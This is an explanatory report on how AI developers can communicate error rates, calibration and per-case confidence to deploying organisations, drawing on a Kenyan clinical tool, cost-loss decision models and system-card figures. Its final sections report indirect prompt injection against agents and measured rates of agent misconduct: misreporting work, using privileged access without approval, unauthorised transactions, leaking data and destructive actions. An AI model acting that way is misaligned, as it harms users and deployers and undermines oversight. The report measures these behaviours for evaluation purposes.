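# How AI developers should communicate error rates and uncertainty to the organisations that deploy their models

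## What a deployer decides, and what a developer can tell it

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence do not build their own models. A developer, such as OpenAI or Google, trains a model and supplies it to others. A deployer, such as a hospital, a bank or a government agency, uses the model in its own product or work. The end user, who may be the deployer's employee or customer, sees the model's individual outputs and acts on them.

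Every model is sometimes wrong, and a deployer depends partly on the developer to learn how often and where. The two main ways a developer can communicate this are to publish an overall figure, such as the share of test questions the model gets wrong, and to have the model state how likely each output is to be right. Either works if people then rely on the model about as much as its accuracy warrants. Otherwise they discard good outputs because they rely on it too little, or accept bad ones because they rely on it too much.

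### A deployment in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients are seen by clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend one as supervised interns. In February 2024 Penda added AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to comment on the officers' notes, to its electronic record system. By that summer the tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In this case OpenAI is the developer, Penda is the deployer, and the clinical officers are the end users.

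The developer's own figures on the model's medical knowledge are in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, a system card being the document a developer publishes on a model together with its safeguards. GPT-4o got 89.4% of a set of US medical licensing questions right. OpenAI added that such tests measure clinical knowledge only, and not how useful the model is in real work. Penda still had to decide whether to adopt the tool, for which tasks, which outputs a person should check, and what to tell the officers. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it did so. (Most of them work at Penda or OpenAI, and OpenAI paid for the study.)

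When Penda adopted the tool, its quality team read 100 randomly chosen cases from early use and scored each output from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). It gave 64 outputs a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and one case had too little documentation to score. None was unsafe, but a tool that gave harmful advice in 3% of cases would still pass such an audit about one time in twenty. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians practising in Kenya later reviewed 1,469 outputs from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, because at a true rate of 7.8%, an audit of 99 cases would find no harmful outputs only about once in 3,000 tries. The tool may have changed between the reviews, but the two groups of reviewers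 probably also judged harm by different standards. Of the 115 outputs, 78 raised only minor concerns, and when the researchers re-examined the major ones, they found that many were judgement calls.

AI Consult's task changed with experience. The first version gave advice only when an officer clicked a button to ask for it. The second, from January 2025, ran in the background at set points in every visit and checked what the officer had written for mistakes. Penda considered speed as well as accuracy. It preferred a fast model to the slower reasoning models, which have advantages on hard medical questions, because officers could not act on advice that came late.

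The second version also sorts its comments by colour. Green means no concern, yellow shows a bell that the officer may open or ignore, and red shows a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. Penda set the thresholds itself. It made missing vital signs a red alert, but relaxed the rule for gaps in the patient's history, because acting on all of those alerts would have meant changing how its clinics take a history.

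The officers' orientation covered the tool's limits, including that it makes errors. In the first month of the second version, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as among colleagues who never saw the alerts. Penda then introduced peer coaching, discussed real cases in which an alert had helped, and showed officers how they compared with one another. The share fell to 20%, according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025). This measure improves whenever an officer heeds an alert, even a wrong one, so it can show too little reliance on the tool but not too much.

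These decisions require different information. Penda chose its tool and its tasks once, for thousands of visits, so an average over many cases suits that choice. An officer looking at one alert needs information about that alert. A rule for when to check outputs also depends on costs. The break-even error rate is the chance of error above which checking an output costs less than accepting it.

### Averages and single cases

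An aggregate error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong over a stated set of cases. GPT-4o's rate on the licensing questions, for example, was 10.6%. Li and Steyvers point out in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) that people can use such a figure as broad guidance but can't tell from it whether a particular output is wrong.

Per-case confidence is an estimate, attached to a single output, of how likely that output is to be right, for instance "80% likely to be correct". Penda's colours look similar, but they rate the officer's notes rather than the model's own comment, and a red alert can mean either that harm is probable or that it would be severe.

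A model's confidence can be good or bad in two separate ways, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. If a model marks 100 answers as 80% likely to be right, about 80 of them should be right. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same test. Discrimination, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well the confidence separates right outputs from wrong ones, regardless of how accurate the stated probabilities are.

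Suppose two models each get 800 of 1,000 questions right. Model A marks every answer as 80%. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't discriminate between right and wrong answers, so the deployer learns nothing beyond the aggregate rate. Model B marks each right answer as 99% and each wrong one as 90%. It is badly calibrated, since the answers marked 90% are never right. Yet a deployer who knew the pattern could send every answer marked below 95% to a person and catch all 200 errors. An end user who took the 90% at face value would accept the wrong answers. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) identifies this kind of misreading as the danger of poor calibration.

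A common measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for model A, which is no better than a coin toss, and 1 for model B. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that AUC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. A model can therefore have a high AUC even if every confidence it gives is too high.

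Li and Steyvers note that rescaling a model's scores can often repair its calibration, while improving its discrimination typically requires changes to its design or training. A deployer that keeps good records of outcomes could therefore recalibrate a model's confidence for its own cases, but it mostly depends on the developer for better discrimination.

### Wrong out of how many?

An aggregate error rate can be calculated with several different denominators. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) contains an example. OpenAI tested two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and sorted the results into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, where the model declined to answer. Newer models have replaced both, so the results are included only to show the arithmetic. The last two rows are calculated from the first three.

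| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, out of questions attempted | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives gpt-5-thinking-mini an accuracy of 22% and a "hallucination rate" of 26%, and readers have to find the abstentions by subtraction. The model's error rate can correctly be reported as 26%, 54% or 33%, depending on what is counted. It gives false answers to 26% of all questions, which is the figure a deployer needs to estimate how many false answers will reach its customers per thousand questions. Of the answers it does give, 54% are wrong, and this figure should matter more to an end user with an answer on the screen. When the model fails to get the answer, it gives a false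 one 33% of the time and otherwise abstains, whereas o4-mini almost never abstains. Comparing the two on accuracy alone would put o4-mini two points ahead, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers.

Developers can count errors in longer outputs per factual claim or per response, and OpenAI did both in the same card. The share of claims with a minor or major error was 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o, and the share of responses with at least one major error was 44% lower. Per-claim and per-response error rates can differ greatly. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, a response with 20 claims has a 33% chance of containing at least one error.

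An error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Agweyu and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 AI Consult outputs. Of these, 3.4% contained fabricated or inaccurate material, 7.8% contained potentially harmful advice, and 1% departed from local clinical guidelines. Penda could honestly have given any of these figures to a clinician who asked for "the error rate".

### The same model among different cases

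The base rate is the share of cases that have the condition being looked for. If 10 scans in 1,000 show a disease, the base rate is 1%. Suppose a model flags 90% of the scans that show the disease (its sensitivity, which is unrelated to metacognitive sensitivity) and passes 95% of those that do not (its specificity). A specialist clinic, where 10% of patients have the disease, and a general screening programme, where 1% do, each use the model on 10,000 scans.

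| | Specialist clinic (10%) | Screening programme (1%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scans with the disease | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Missed | 100 | 10 |
| False alarms | 450 | 495 |
| False alarms as a share of all flags | 33% | 85% |
| Aggregate error rate | 5.50% | 5.05% |

The model is the same in both places. But a doctor at the clinic who believes a flag will be right two times in three, and a doctor at the screening programme less than one time in six. Nobody could see this from the aggregate error rate, which is slightly lower where the flags are worse. (A model that never flagged anything would do better still in the screening programme, with an error rate of 1%.)

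Per-case confidence has the same problem. If a developer calibrated the model on patients like the clinic's, the model would give a flag 67% confidence, but in the screening programme only 15% of flags marked 67% would be right.

A deployer that knows its own base rate can do this calculation if the developer publishes sensitivity and specificity separately. False alarms make up (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) of all cases, and correct flags make up sensitivity × base rate. The result is reliable only if sensitivity and specificity are the same in the deployer's setting, and they may not be, for example if the screening programme sees earlier and fainter disease. Base rates also change over time. At Penda, among officers who saw the alerts, the share of visits that set off a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Korom and colleagues attribute the fall to learning. If officers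 make fewer mistakes, a growing share of the remaining alerts will be false, other things being equal.

### Understanding, reliance and decisions

If a developer tells the screening programme that 85 flags in 100 will be false alarms, the doctors may not be able to say what this implies for the next flag. Even if they can, they may not treat the flags differently. If they do treat them differently, their decisions about patients may get better or worse.

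Appropriate reliance belongs to the middle step. It means accepting outputs that are right and checking or rejecting those that are wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured it. They distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude. People can trust a system without good reason, or distrust it and have to use it anyway. Appropriate reliance also differs from accepting the right share of outputs. If a model is right in 80 of 100 outputs, a user who accepts 80 at random will, on average, accept 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones. A user who accepts 76 right outputs and 4 wrong ones accepts the same number but relies on the model far more appropriately. To do that, the user needs some information about individual cases, from the model or from their own knowledge.

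Agreement between user and model is a poor measure of reliance because, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes, the user may already have held the same view. Many researchers therefore record the user's decision both before and after the advice. If the user's first decision was right and the advice is wrong, switching to the advice is over-reliance. If the first decision was wrong and the advice is right, keeping the first decision is what *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calls "incorrect self-reliance".

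In the Penda records, Agweyu and colleagues found that officers acted at least partly on 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%), but on only 22% of the beneficial ones. These figures don't necessarily show that officers relied on the model more when it was wrong, because most of the major cases the researchers rechecked were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the officer's notes. An officer who then left the notes unchanged had agreed with the model but may not have relied on it.

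Good advice does not guarantee better decisions or better results for patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a randomised trial of the second version with 103 clinical officers. Expert reviewers judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of 1,000 red alerts. Officers followed it fully in 19.5% of those cases and partly in 57.3%. Reviewers were more likely to rate diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate when officers had the tool. Yet treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

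The trial compared having the tool with not having it, and did not compare ways of stating its errors. Studies that do compare formats most often measure understanding, which an experimenter can check with a few questions, and least often measure decisions inside working organisations. Even among experiments on reliance, 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, mostly lay people and crowd workers, who were not responsible for running a clinic or setting thresholds.

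## What each kind of number is worth in theory

A figure about a model's errors is worth something to a deployer only if it changes what the deployer does. Weather forecasters have long taken the same view of forecasts. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) quote Allan Murphy, a pioneer in evaluating forecasts, who wrote that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value". They then introduce a simple model of what a forecast is worth to its user. Their model gives the most that a number could be worth, because it assumes that people always choose the cheapest option. Only experiments can show whether they do.

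### When a check pays for itself

The cost-loss model dates from the early twentieth century. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* sets out a version in which a bad event, such as ice on a road, might happen. Someone can pay C to protect against it, or do nothing and lose L if it happens. If the chance of the event is p, doing nothing costs p × L on average, so protection is cheaper whenever p is greater than C/L.

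For a deployer, the event is a wrong output and the protection is checking the output. C is the cost of one check, L is the loss from an uncaught error, and C/L is the error rate at which checking breaks even.

Suppose an insurer uses a model to read 10,000 claim forms a month, and the model gets 5% of them wrong. Checking a form costs $2 and catches any error, while an uncaught error costs $30. Checking therefore breaks even at an error rate of 2/30, or 6.7%.

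If the insurer knows only the aggregate error rate, it has to treat every output as having a 5% chance of being wrong. That is below the break-even rate, so the insurer should check nothing and accept 500 errors at $30 each, or $15,000 a month. Checking everything would cost $20,000.

Suppose the model also outputs a confidence level for each case, which splits the outputs into 8,000 with a 1% chance of error and 2,000 with a 21% chance. The aggregate error rate is still 5% (80 errors in the high-confidence group and 420 in the low-confidence one), but the low-confidence group is well above break-even. Checking that group costs $4,000, and the 80 undetected errors in the other group cost $2,400, for a total of $6,400.

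Richardson compares this saving with what perfect information would save. An insurer that knew exactly which 500 outputs were wrong would check only those, for $1,000. The most that any information could save is $14,000 a month, and using the model's confidence saves $8,600, or 61% of that maximum.

The same figure comes from a formula. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that go to a checker (420 of 500, or 84%), F the share of right outputs that go to one (1,580 of 9,500, or 16.6%), and o the aggregate error rate. For a deployer whose break-even rate is above o, Richardson's expression for value simplifies to

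value = H − F × C/(L − C) × (1 − o)/o

H and F describe the model's confidence, and C and L describe the deployer's situation. A developer that knows only H and F cannot say how much its model's confidence is worth to a particular deployer.

### The same confidence for different deployers

Four deployers might use this model on 10,000 outputs a month, each paying $2 for a check but losing different amounts from an error.

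| Loss per uncaught error | Break-even error rate | Check nothing | Check everything | Check the doubtful 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 | 40% | **$2,500** | $20,000 | $4,400 |
| $30 (the insurer) | 6.7% | $15,000 | $20,000 | **$6,400** |
| $100 | 2% | $50,000 | $20,000 | **$12,000** |
| $400 | 0.5% | $200,000 | **$20,000** | $36,000 |

The cheapest policy in each row is in bold. Knowing the model's confidence doesn't help the deployers in the top and bottom rows. One should accept every output and the other should check every output, regardless of confidence, and both could have worked this out from the aggregate rate. Only deployers with a break-even rate between 1% and 21% benefit from knowing the confidence.

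This is an argument for giving deployers probabilities instead of a warning flag. A developer that marks some outputs "low confidence" has picked one threshold for all its customers, and as Richardson points out, nobody can pick a suitable threshold without knowing the user's costs. In Richardson's rainfall data from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, a yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead was worth up to 40% of a perfect forecast to users with a C/L of about 0.3, but nothing to users below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users, and helped all of them at least as much as the yes-or-no forecast did. *Communicating Probability Forecasts* (Mylne, 2023) also lists as a strength of probabilities that each user can weigh them against their own risks.

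The example assumes that the insurer's checkers catch every error, but real checkers miss some. If they catch only a share k of errors, the break-even rate rises to C/(k × L), which follows from Richardson's general version of the model for imperfect protection. At k = 70%, the break-even rate is 9.5%, and the doubtful outputs are still worth checking. If checkers caught less than about 32% of errors, the break-even rate would be above 21% and no check in this example would be worth its cost.

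Losses also vary from one output to the next. A 1% chance of a $300 mistake costs $3 on average and justifies a $2 check, while a 21% chance of a $5 mistake costs $1.05 on average and does not. So the deployer needs to combine the model's confidence with its own estimate of the loss in each case. Deployers that are willing to pay extra to avoid a large loss should check at lower probabilities than C/L. Richardson thinks most users are probably like this.

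### When local cases differ from the test

All of this assumed that the published 5% was also the insurer's own error rate. If the insurer's rate is really 10% and it trusts the published figure, it will check nothing and lose $30,000 a month to 1,000 errors. Checking everything would cost $20,000.

This can happen even if the model has not got worse. Suppose 70% of the developer's test forms were typed and 30% were handwritten, and the model had a 2% error rate on typed forms and 12% on handwritten ones. Its overall error rate would be 5%. If 80% of the insurer's forms are handwritten, the same model has a 10% error rate there. *Forecast verification*, a reference website by meteorologists, warns that pooled results can hide variation in performance and lean towards the most common kind of case in the sample.

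If the developer published separate error rates for typed and handwritten forms, the insurer could work out its own 10% error rate. It could also check only the handwritten forms, for $17,200 in all. Error rates by type of case therefore partly substitute for per-case confidence, as long as the rate for each type holds for the deployer's own cases.

A margin of error around the published rate does not account for the possibility that a deployer's cases may differ in kind from the test questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the broader universe of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample, but both concern questions like those in the test.

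If the overall error rate rises to 10%, how useful per-case confidence remains depends on where the extra errors are. If the insurer simply has more doubtful forms (45% of the total, still with 21% errors), the stated chances remain right, and checking the doubtful forms brings the total cost to $10,650. If error rates in both groups double, to 2% and 42%, the stated chances are wrong but still lead the insurer to check the right forms, at a total cost of $8,800. The danger comes when all the extra errors fall among the high-confidence outputs. Their error rate rises from 1% to 7.25%, and an insurer that continues to accept them unchecked pays $21,400, more than it would cost to check everything.

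That insurer would also be slow to notice, because it checks only doubtful outputs. It could protect itself by checking a random 200 of the confident ones each month, for $400. It should find about 2 errors if their error rate is still 1%, and 14 or 15 if it has risen to 7.25%.

### Wrong labels on a good ranking

Confidence scores can also lose their value when the stated probabilities are wrong, even if the model still distinguishes right from wrong outputs as well as before. Suppose the model picks out the same 2,000 doubtful outputs but gives each a 5% chance of error when the true figure is 21%. An insurer that trusts that figure sees no output with a chance of error above 6.7%, so it checks nothing, pays $15,000 again and loses the whole gain.

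If the model had stated 10%, it would still have been badly wrong, but the insurer would have checked the right outputs and lost nothing. Poor calibration costs a deployer money only when the true and stated chances of error fall on opposite sides of its break-even rate. The developer can't count on a wrong figure being harmless, because other deployers will have different break-even rates. For a deployer that loses $15 per error and breaks even at 13%, a stated 10% would be just as harmful as 5%.

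The insurer can fix this for $200 by checking 100 of the outputs marked 5%. It should find about 21 errors, which puts the true rate between 14% and 30% with 95% confidence. That range is far enough above break-even to make the decision clear, and the insurer can relabel the whole group. Forecasters routinely correct their probabilities this way.

A small sample supports only a few such corrections. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, notes that the method works poorly when there are nearly as many confidence levels as cases. When each level contains only one output, every observed error rate is either 0 or 100%, so the corrected labels fit the sample perfectly but don't help predict errors in new outputs.

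### How precise is a published rate?

A published error rate is an estimate from a limited test. With n independent test items and an observed error rate p, its standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side. For 20 errors in 400 items, a rate of 5%, the interval is 2.9% to 7.1%. The insurer's break-even rate is inside that interval, so the test can't show whether checking everything would be cheaper than checking nothing. With the same 5% rate on 1,000 items, the interval would be 3.6% to 6.4%, entirely below break-even.

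This uncertainty matters little when the rate is close to break-even, because the two policies then cost about the same. If the true rate were 7%, checking nothing would cost $21,000, only $1,000 more than checking everything. By comparison, the shift to 10% cost the insurer $10,000.

However, the formula can make a rate look more precise than it is when test questions come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. The model tends to get related questions right or wrong together, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that the correct standard error was three times the simple one on DROP, a reading test, and 1.9 times the simple one on MGSM, which puts the same maths problems in many languages. If the insurer's 400 test items were as closely related as MGSM's, the interval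 would widen to about 1% to 9%.

The usual 95% intervals are also less reliable for small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of tests in which they knew the true rate. With 100 items, the intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items they contained it less often. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which standard software can calculate. For 20 errors in 400 items, the Wilson interval is 3.3% to 7.6%.

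The usual formula fails when a test finds no errors, because it gives an interval of zero width. The rule of three can be used instead. It says that after n items with no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is because a model with error rate p gets all n items right with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. This is the calculation behind the 3% harm rate that Penda's audit could have missed.

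The number of outputs a deployer needs to check without finding an error depends on its break-even error rate. For the insurer, 45 outputs without an error would be enough to show that the rate is below break-even. A deployer that loses $3,000 per error has a break-even rate of 0.067% and would need 4,500.

If the insurer checks nothing, choosing a model with a 4% error rate over one with 5% would save it $3,000 a month. But if each developer tested its model on a different 400 items, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.9 percentage points either way. Testing both models on the same items would reduce the margin, because some questions are hard for every model and affect both scores. If the correlation between the models' scores were 0.5, the margin would be 2.0 points, still too wide to tell which is better. Miller recommends that developers report such paired differences with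 their standard errors, which a deployer can't calculate from two separate headline scores.

### Errors over a long task

Many deployers now use models as agents, which carry out a task in a series of steps. If a model makes an error in 1% of steps, and errors in different steps are independent, the chance of at least one error in n steps is 1 − 0.99^n. This is 7% for 7 steps, 18% for 20 and 63% for 100. If the insurer's costs applied to whole tasks, and no later step repaired an earlier error, the error rate for a seven-step task would already be above break-even.

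The share of tasks that fail depends heavily on whether errors are independent. Suppose a model makes an error on 1% of steps in a set of 20-step tasks. Only 1% of the tasks fail if all the errors occur in tasks that go wrong at every step, but 20% fail if no task has more than one error. For 100-step tasks, the range is 1% to 100%. A per-step rate is therefore a poor substitute for the share of whole tasks that fail, and a developer that has measured that share should publish it, along with the length of the tasks.

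It also matters whether an agent fails on the same tasks in every run. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) contrasts two agents with the same accuracy. One always fails on the same tasks, so a deployer can identify those tasks and assign them to people. The other fails on different tasks each time, so the deployer can't set them aside in advance. The comment draws on tests of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in which most agents could not distinguish the tasks they would complete correctly from those they would fail.

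### One score for confidence, and what it hides

Developers and researchers often sum up the quality of per-case confidence with the Brier score. This is the average, over all outputs, of the squared difference between the stated chance of error and the actual result, which counts as 1 if the output was wrong and 0 if it was right. Lower scores are better. The Brier score rewards honesty because, if an output's true chance of error is 21%, stating 21% gives a better expected score than stating any other figure.

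In 1973 Murphy showed that the score breaks down into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures calibration as the average squared gap between the stated and observed error rates, so 0 is perfect. Siegert shows that relabelling each group with its observed rate would improve the score by this amount. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's observed error rate and the overall rate. It is closely related to discrimination, and higher is better. Uncertainty is o(1 − o), where o is the overall error rate, so the confidence labels don't affect it. In the insurer's case it is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475.

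The table applies this to the insurer's model with four sets of labels, and to an imaginary rival with the same 5% error rate. The rival correctly labels 150 outputs as certain to be wrong and the rest as having a 3.6% chance of error.

| Stated chance of error | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | AUC | Insurer's monthly cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% for every output | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.50 | $15,000 |
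| 1% and 21% (both correct) | 0 | 0.0064 | 0.0411 | 0.84 | $6,400 |
| 1% and 10% | 0.0024 | 0.0064 | 0.0435 | 0.84 | $6,400 |
| 1% and 5% | 0.0051 | 0.0064 | 0.0462 | 0.84 | $15,000 |
| Rival: 100% and 3.6% | 0 | 0.0137 | 0.0338 | 0.65 | $10,800 |

Stating 5% for every output is calibrated but useless, a problem that *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes for near-constant predictors in general. AUC is 0.84 for all three versions of the split, even the one that wipes out the insurer's gain. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes reporting calibration, AUC and the Brier score together, which would expose both problems.

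The rival has the best Brier score in the table, but it would cost the insurer $4,400 a month more than the correctly labelled split. It identifies 150 errors with certainty, but the other 350 are among outputs whose error rate is too low to make checking worthwhile. The rival would suit the deployer that loses only $5 per error, because it is the only model whose confidence would save that deployer any money.

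This is because the Brier score implicitly averages over deployers with every C/L ratio. Richardson explains that the Brier skill score, which measures improvement over always stating the base rate, equals the share of possible savings that users would make if their ratios were spread evenly from 0 to 1. The insurer's correctly labelled model has a skill score of 13%, but the insurer itself gets 61% of the possible savings. Real ratios seem to cluster near the bottom of the range. Those Richardson collected include 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.01 to 0.12 for fuelling aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. If AI deployers' ratios are similarly low, a developer that picks models by Brier score alone may pick ones that serve its customers worse.

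*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) separates three senses in which a forecast can be good. A forecast has consistency if it matches what the forecaster believes, quality if it matches what happens, and value if it helps someone make a better decision. *Forecast verification* gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but almost no value. Murphy also noted that higher quality on a single measure does not always bring higher value, as with the rival model.

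For an AI developer, consistency would mean publishing the error rate it expects customers to see. If its trials with customers lead it to expect 10%, publishing a benchmark result of 5% is inconsistent, even if that result is accurate. Deployers can measure quality on their own cases and work out value from their own costs, but they can do little to check consistency from outside.

### Which decisions need which number

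The aggregate error rate is enough for decisions that treat all outputs alike. A deployer can use it to budget for losses, choose between checking every output and checking none, and compare models when it will check all or none of their outputs. It is also the natural figure to monitor over time, provided the deployer measures it on its own cases. To decide which outputs to check, or whether to override a particular one, the deployer needs per-case confidence or other information about the case.

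Whether to adopt a model can depend on both the aggregate error rate and the uncertainty of individual outputs. Suppose the model saves the insurer $1 per form before counting errors. If the insurer must accept every output, errors cost $1.50 per form, so it should not adopt the model. If it can check the most doubtful fifth of the outputs, errors and checks together cost 64 cents per form, so it should adopt the model.

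To make that calculation before buying, the insurer needs to know how often the model will express low confidence and how often those outputs will be wrong. A developer could publish a short table showing the share of test outputs in each band of stated confidence and the error rate within each band. The table for the insurer's model would have two rows, one for high-confidence outputs (80% of the total, with 1% wrong) and one for low-confidence outputs (20% of the total, with 21% wrong). Any deployer could use the table to calculate the aggregate error rate, put in its own costs, and later compare each row with a sample of its own cases.

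## What developers publish and what the rules require

The insurer in the cost examples knew its model's error rate. A real insurer would have to find it out, and would probably start with the developer's system card. These documents are long, but only a small part of them is about ordinary mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes what was then the company's most capable broadly released model. In the version published on launch day, September 3, the chapters on alignment and on monitoring the model's reasoning run from page 20 to page 70, while the chapter on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) takes up about a page.

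### Errors in conversations that users had flagged

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card of August 2025 came closer to what a deployer needs. OpenAI ran its models on prompts typical of ChatGPT traffic and found at least one major factual error in 11.6% of gpt-5-main's responses and 20.6% of GPT-4o's. A deployer whose customers asked similar questions could use those figures as a rough forecast of its own error rate.

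By September 2026 OpenAI had changed the test. For GPT-6 Astra it used ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. It measured how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the error the user had flagged. OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and gives the rates in a chart. It warns against reading them as production rates, which it expects to be much lower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October, include the same kind of test.

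An error rate measured on flagged conversations is of little use to the insurer, whose break-even error rate was 6.7%. A model that made errors in 30% of flagged conversations might make them on 2% of the insurer's own forms or on 10%, and those two rates call for opposite policies.

Even the comparison between the two models is hard to interpret. Suppose an old and a new model each make errors in 5% of all conversations, but mostly in different ones. A tester collects conversations in which the old model made errors and runs both models on them again. The old model might make errors again in 60% of them and the new one in 20%. The new model would appear to make a third as many errors, although the two are equally accurate overall. Some of Astra's advantage could come from this effect. How much depends on what share of the flagged conversations were with GPT-5.6 Sol itself rather than with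 older models. The effect distorts the count of repeated errors more than the other measure, because a new model can avoid its predecessor's mistake and make a different one.

Users can also flag only the errors they notice. A customer will often catch a wrong opening time but may never catch an invented contract clause. A deployer probably has the most to lose from the errors users miss, and a test built from complaints will contain few of them.

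### Why developers test on hard cases

OpenAI also chose difficult cases for much of the rest of the card. Its main safety tests use conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it picked coding tasks that make a model more likely to misreport its work. In both cases, OpenAI says the rates do not represent normal use. OpenAI had already given this warning about its safety tests in the GPT-5.2 card, where it explained that models had come close to the top score on its earlier, easier tests.

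Developers have a sound statistical reason to test on hard cases. A tester needs about 23,500 cases per model to show reliably that a new model has cut an error rate from 0.2% to 0.1%, but only about 200 to show a cut from 20% to 10%. Both figures assume the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hard cases produce higher error rates, so developers need fewer of them to find out which of two models is better, which is what they most need to know while building one.

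A deployer also needs to know how often the model fails on ordinary cases, and a developer could measure that separately. In a random sample of 3,000 conversations, an error rate of 5% would have a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. That rate would still be an average over the developer's own users, so a hospital or an insurer would learn more if the developer also reported error rates by subject.

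The nearest thing to such a sample in the Astra card is a simulation. OpenAI simulated how Astra would have handled more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and labelled the results for misaligned behaviour, such as using privileged access without clear approval. Astra received about 53% fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol at the higher severity levels. OpenAI cautions that the result mainly indicates risk inside the company, because outside customers use the agent differently.

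A deployer can use the same method. For example, an insurer that has last year's claim forms and a record of the correct reading of each one can test a new model on them before switching. This would give the insurer an error rate for its own cases, which no system card can provide.

### Per question, per attempt and per task

Attackers can hide instructions in the web pages and emails that an agent reads, for example to forward a customer's data. This is called indirect prompt injection, and the Astra card contains two very different figures for it. In OpenAI's internal test, the model withstood 99.79% of attacks, so it failed in 0.21%. In a test by Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attacks to probe AI systems, the estimated success rate of the attacks was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

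The two tests used different attacks and counted results differently. OpenAI averaged over single queries, while the 8.5% is the chance that at least one attack succeeds in 15 attempts at the same scenario. As with errors over a long task, the rate per attempt depends on how the failures cluster. It could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%, so it helps that Gray Swan's chart also shows results for 1 and 10 attempts. The figure for 15 attempts suits an agent that reads public web pages, where an attacker can keep trying, and the figure for one attempt suits a system that locks out a sender after the first suspicious message.

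The denominators are harder to see in OpenAI's tests of office work. Models had to complete tasks in realistic email, sales and project management applications, where ambiguous instructions and complex permissions made mistakes likely. OpenAI ran each model with and without a "confirmation policy", meaning instructions on when to stop and ask for the user's approval. These are some of the results.

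| Share of tasks with an unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All kinds | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's rate for unauthorised transactions is twice its rate for all kinds of mistake together. This is possible only if OpenAI calculated the rate for each kind over a different set of tasks, presumably those where that mistake could happen. A deployer whose agent mostly makes purchases should start from the second row, because the first row includes many tasks with nothing to buy.

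The table also shows how much the rate depends on the deployer's instructions. The confirmation policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate by more than half. OpenAI describes the policy as the default for users, but a company that writes its own instructions for an agent can't assume it will get the lower rate.

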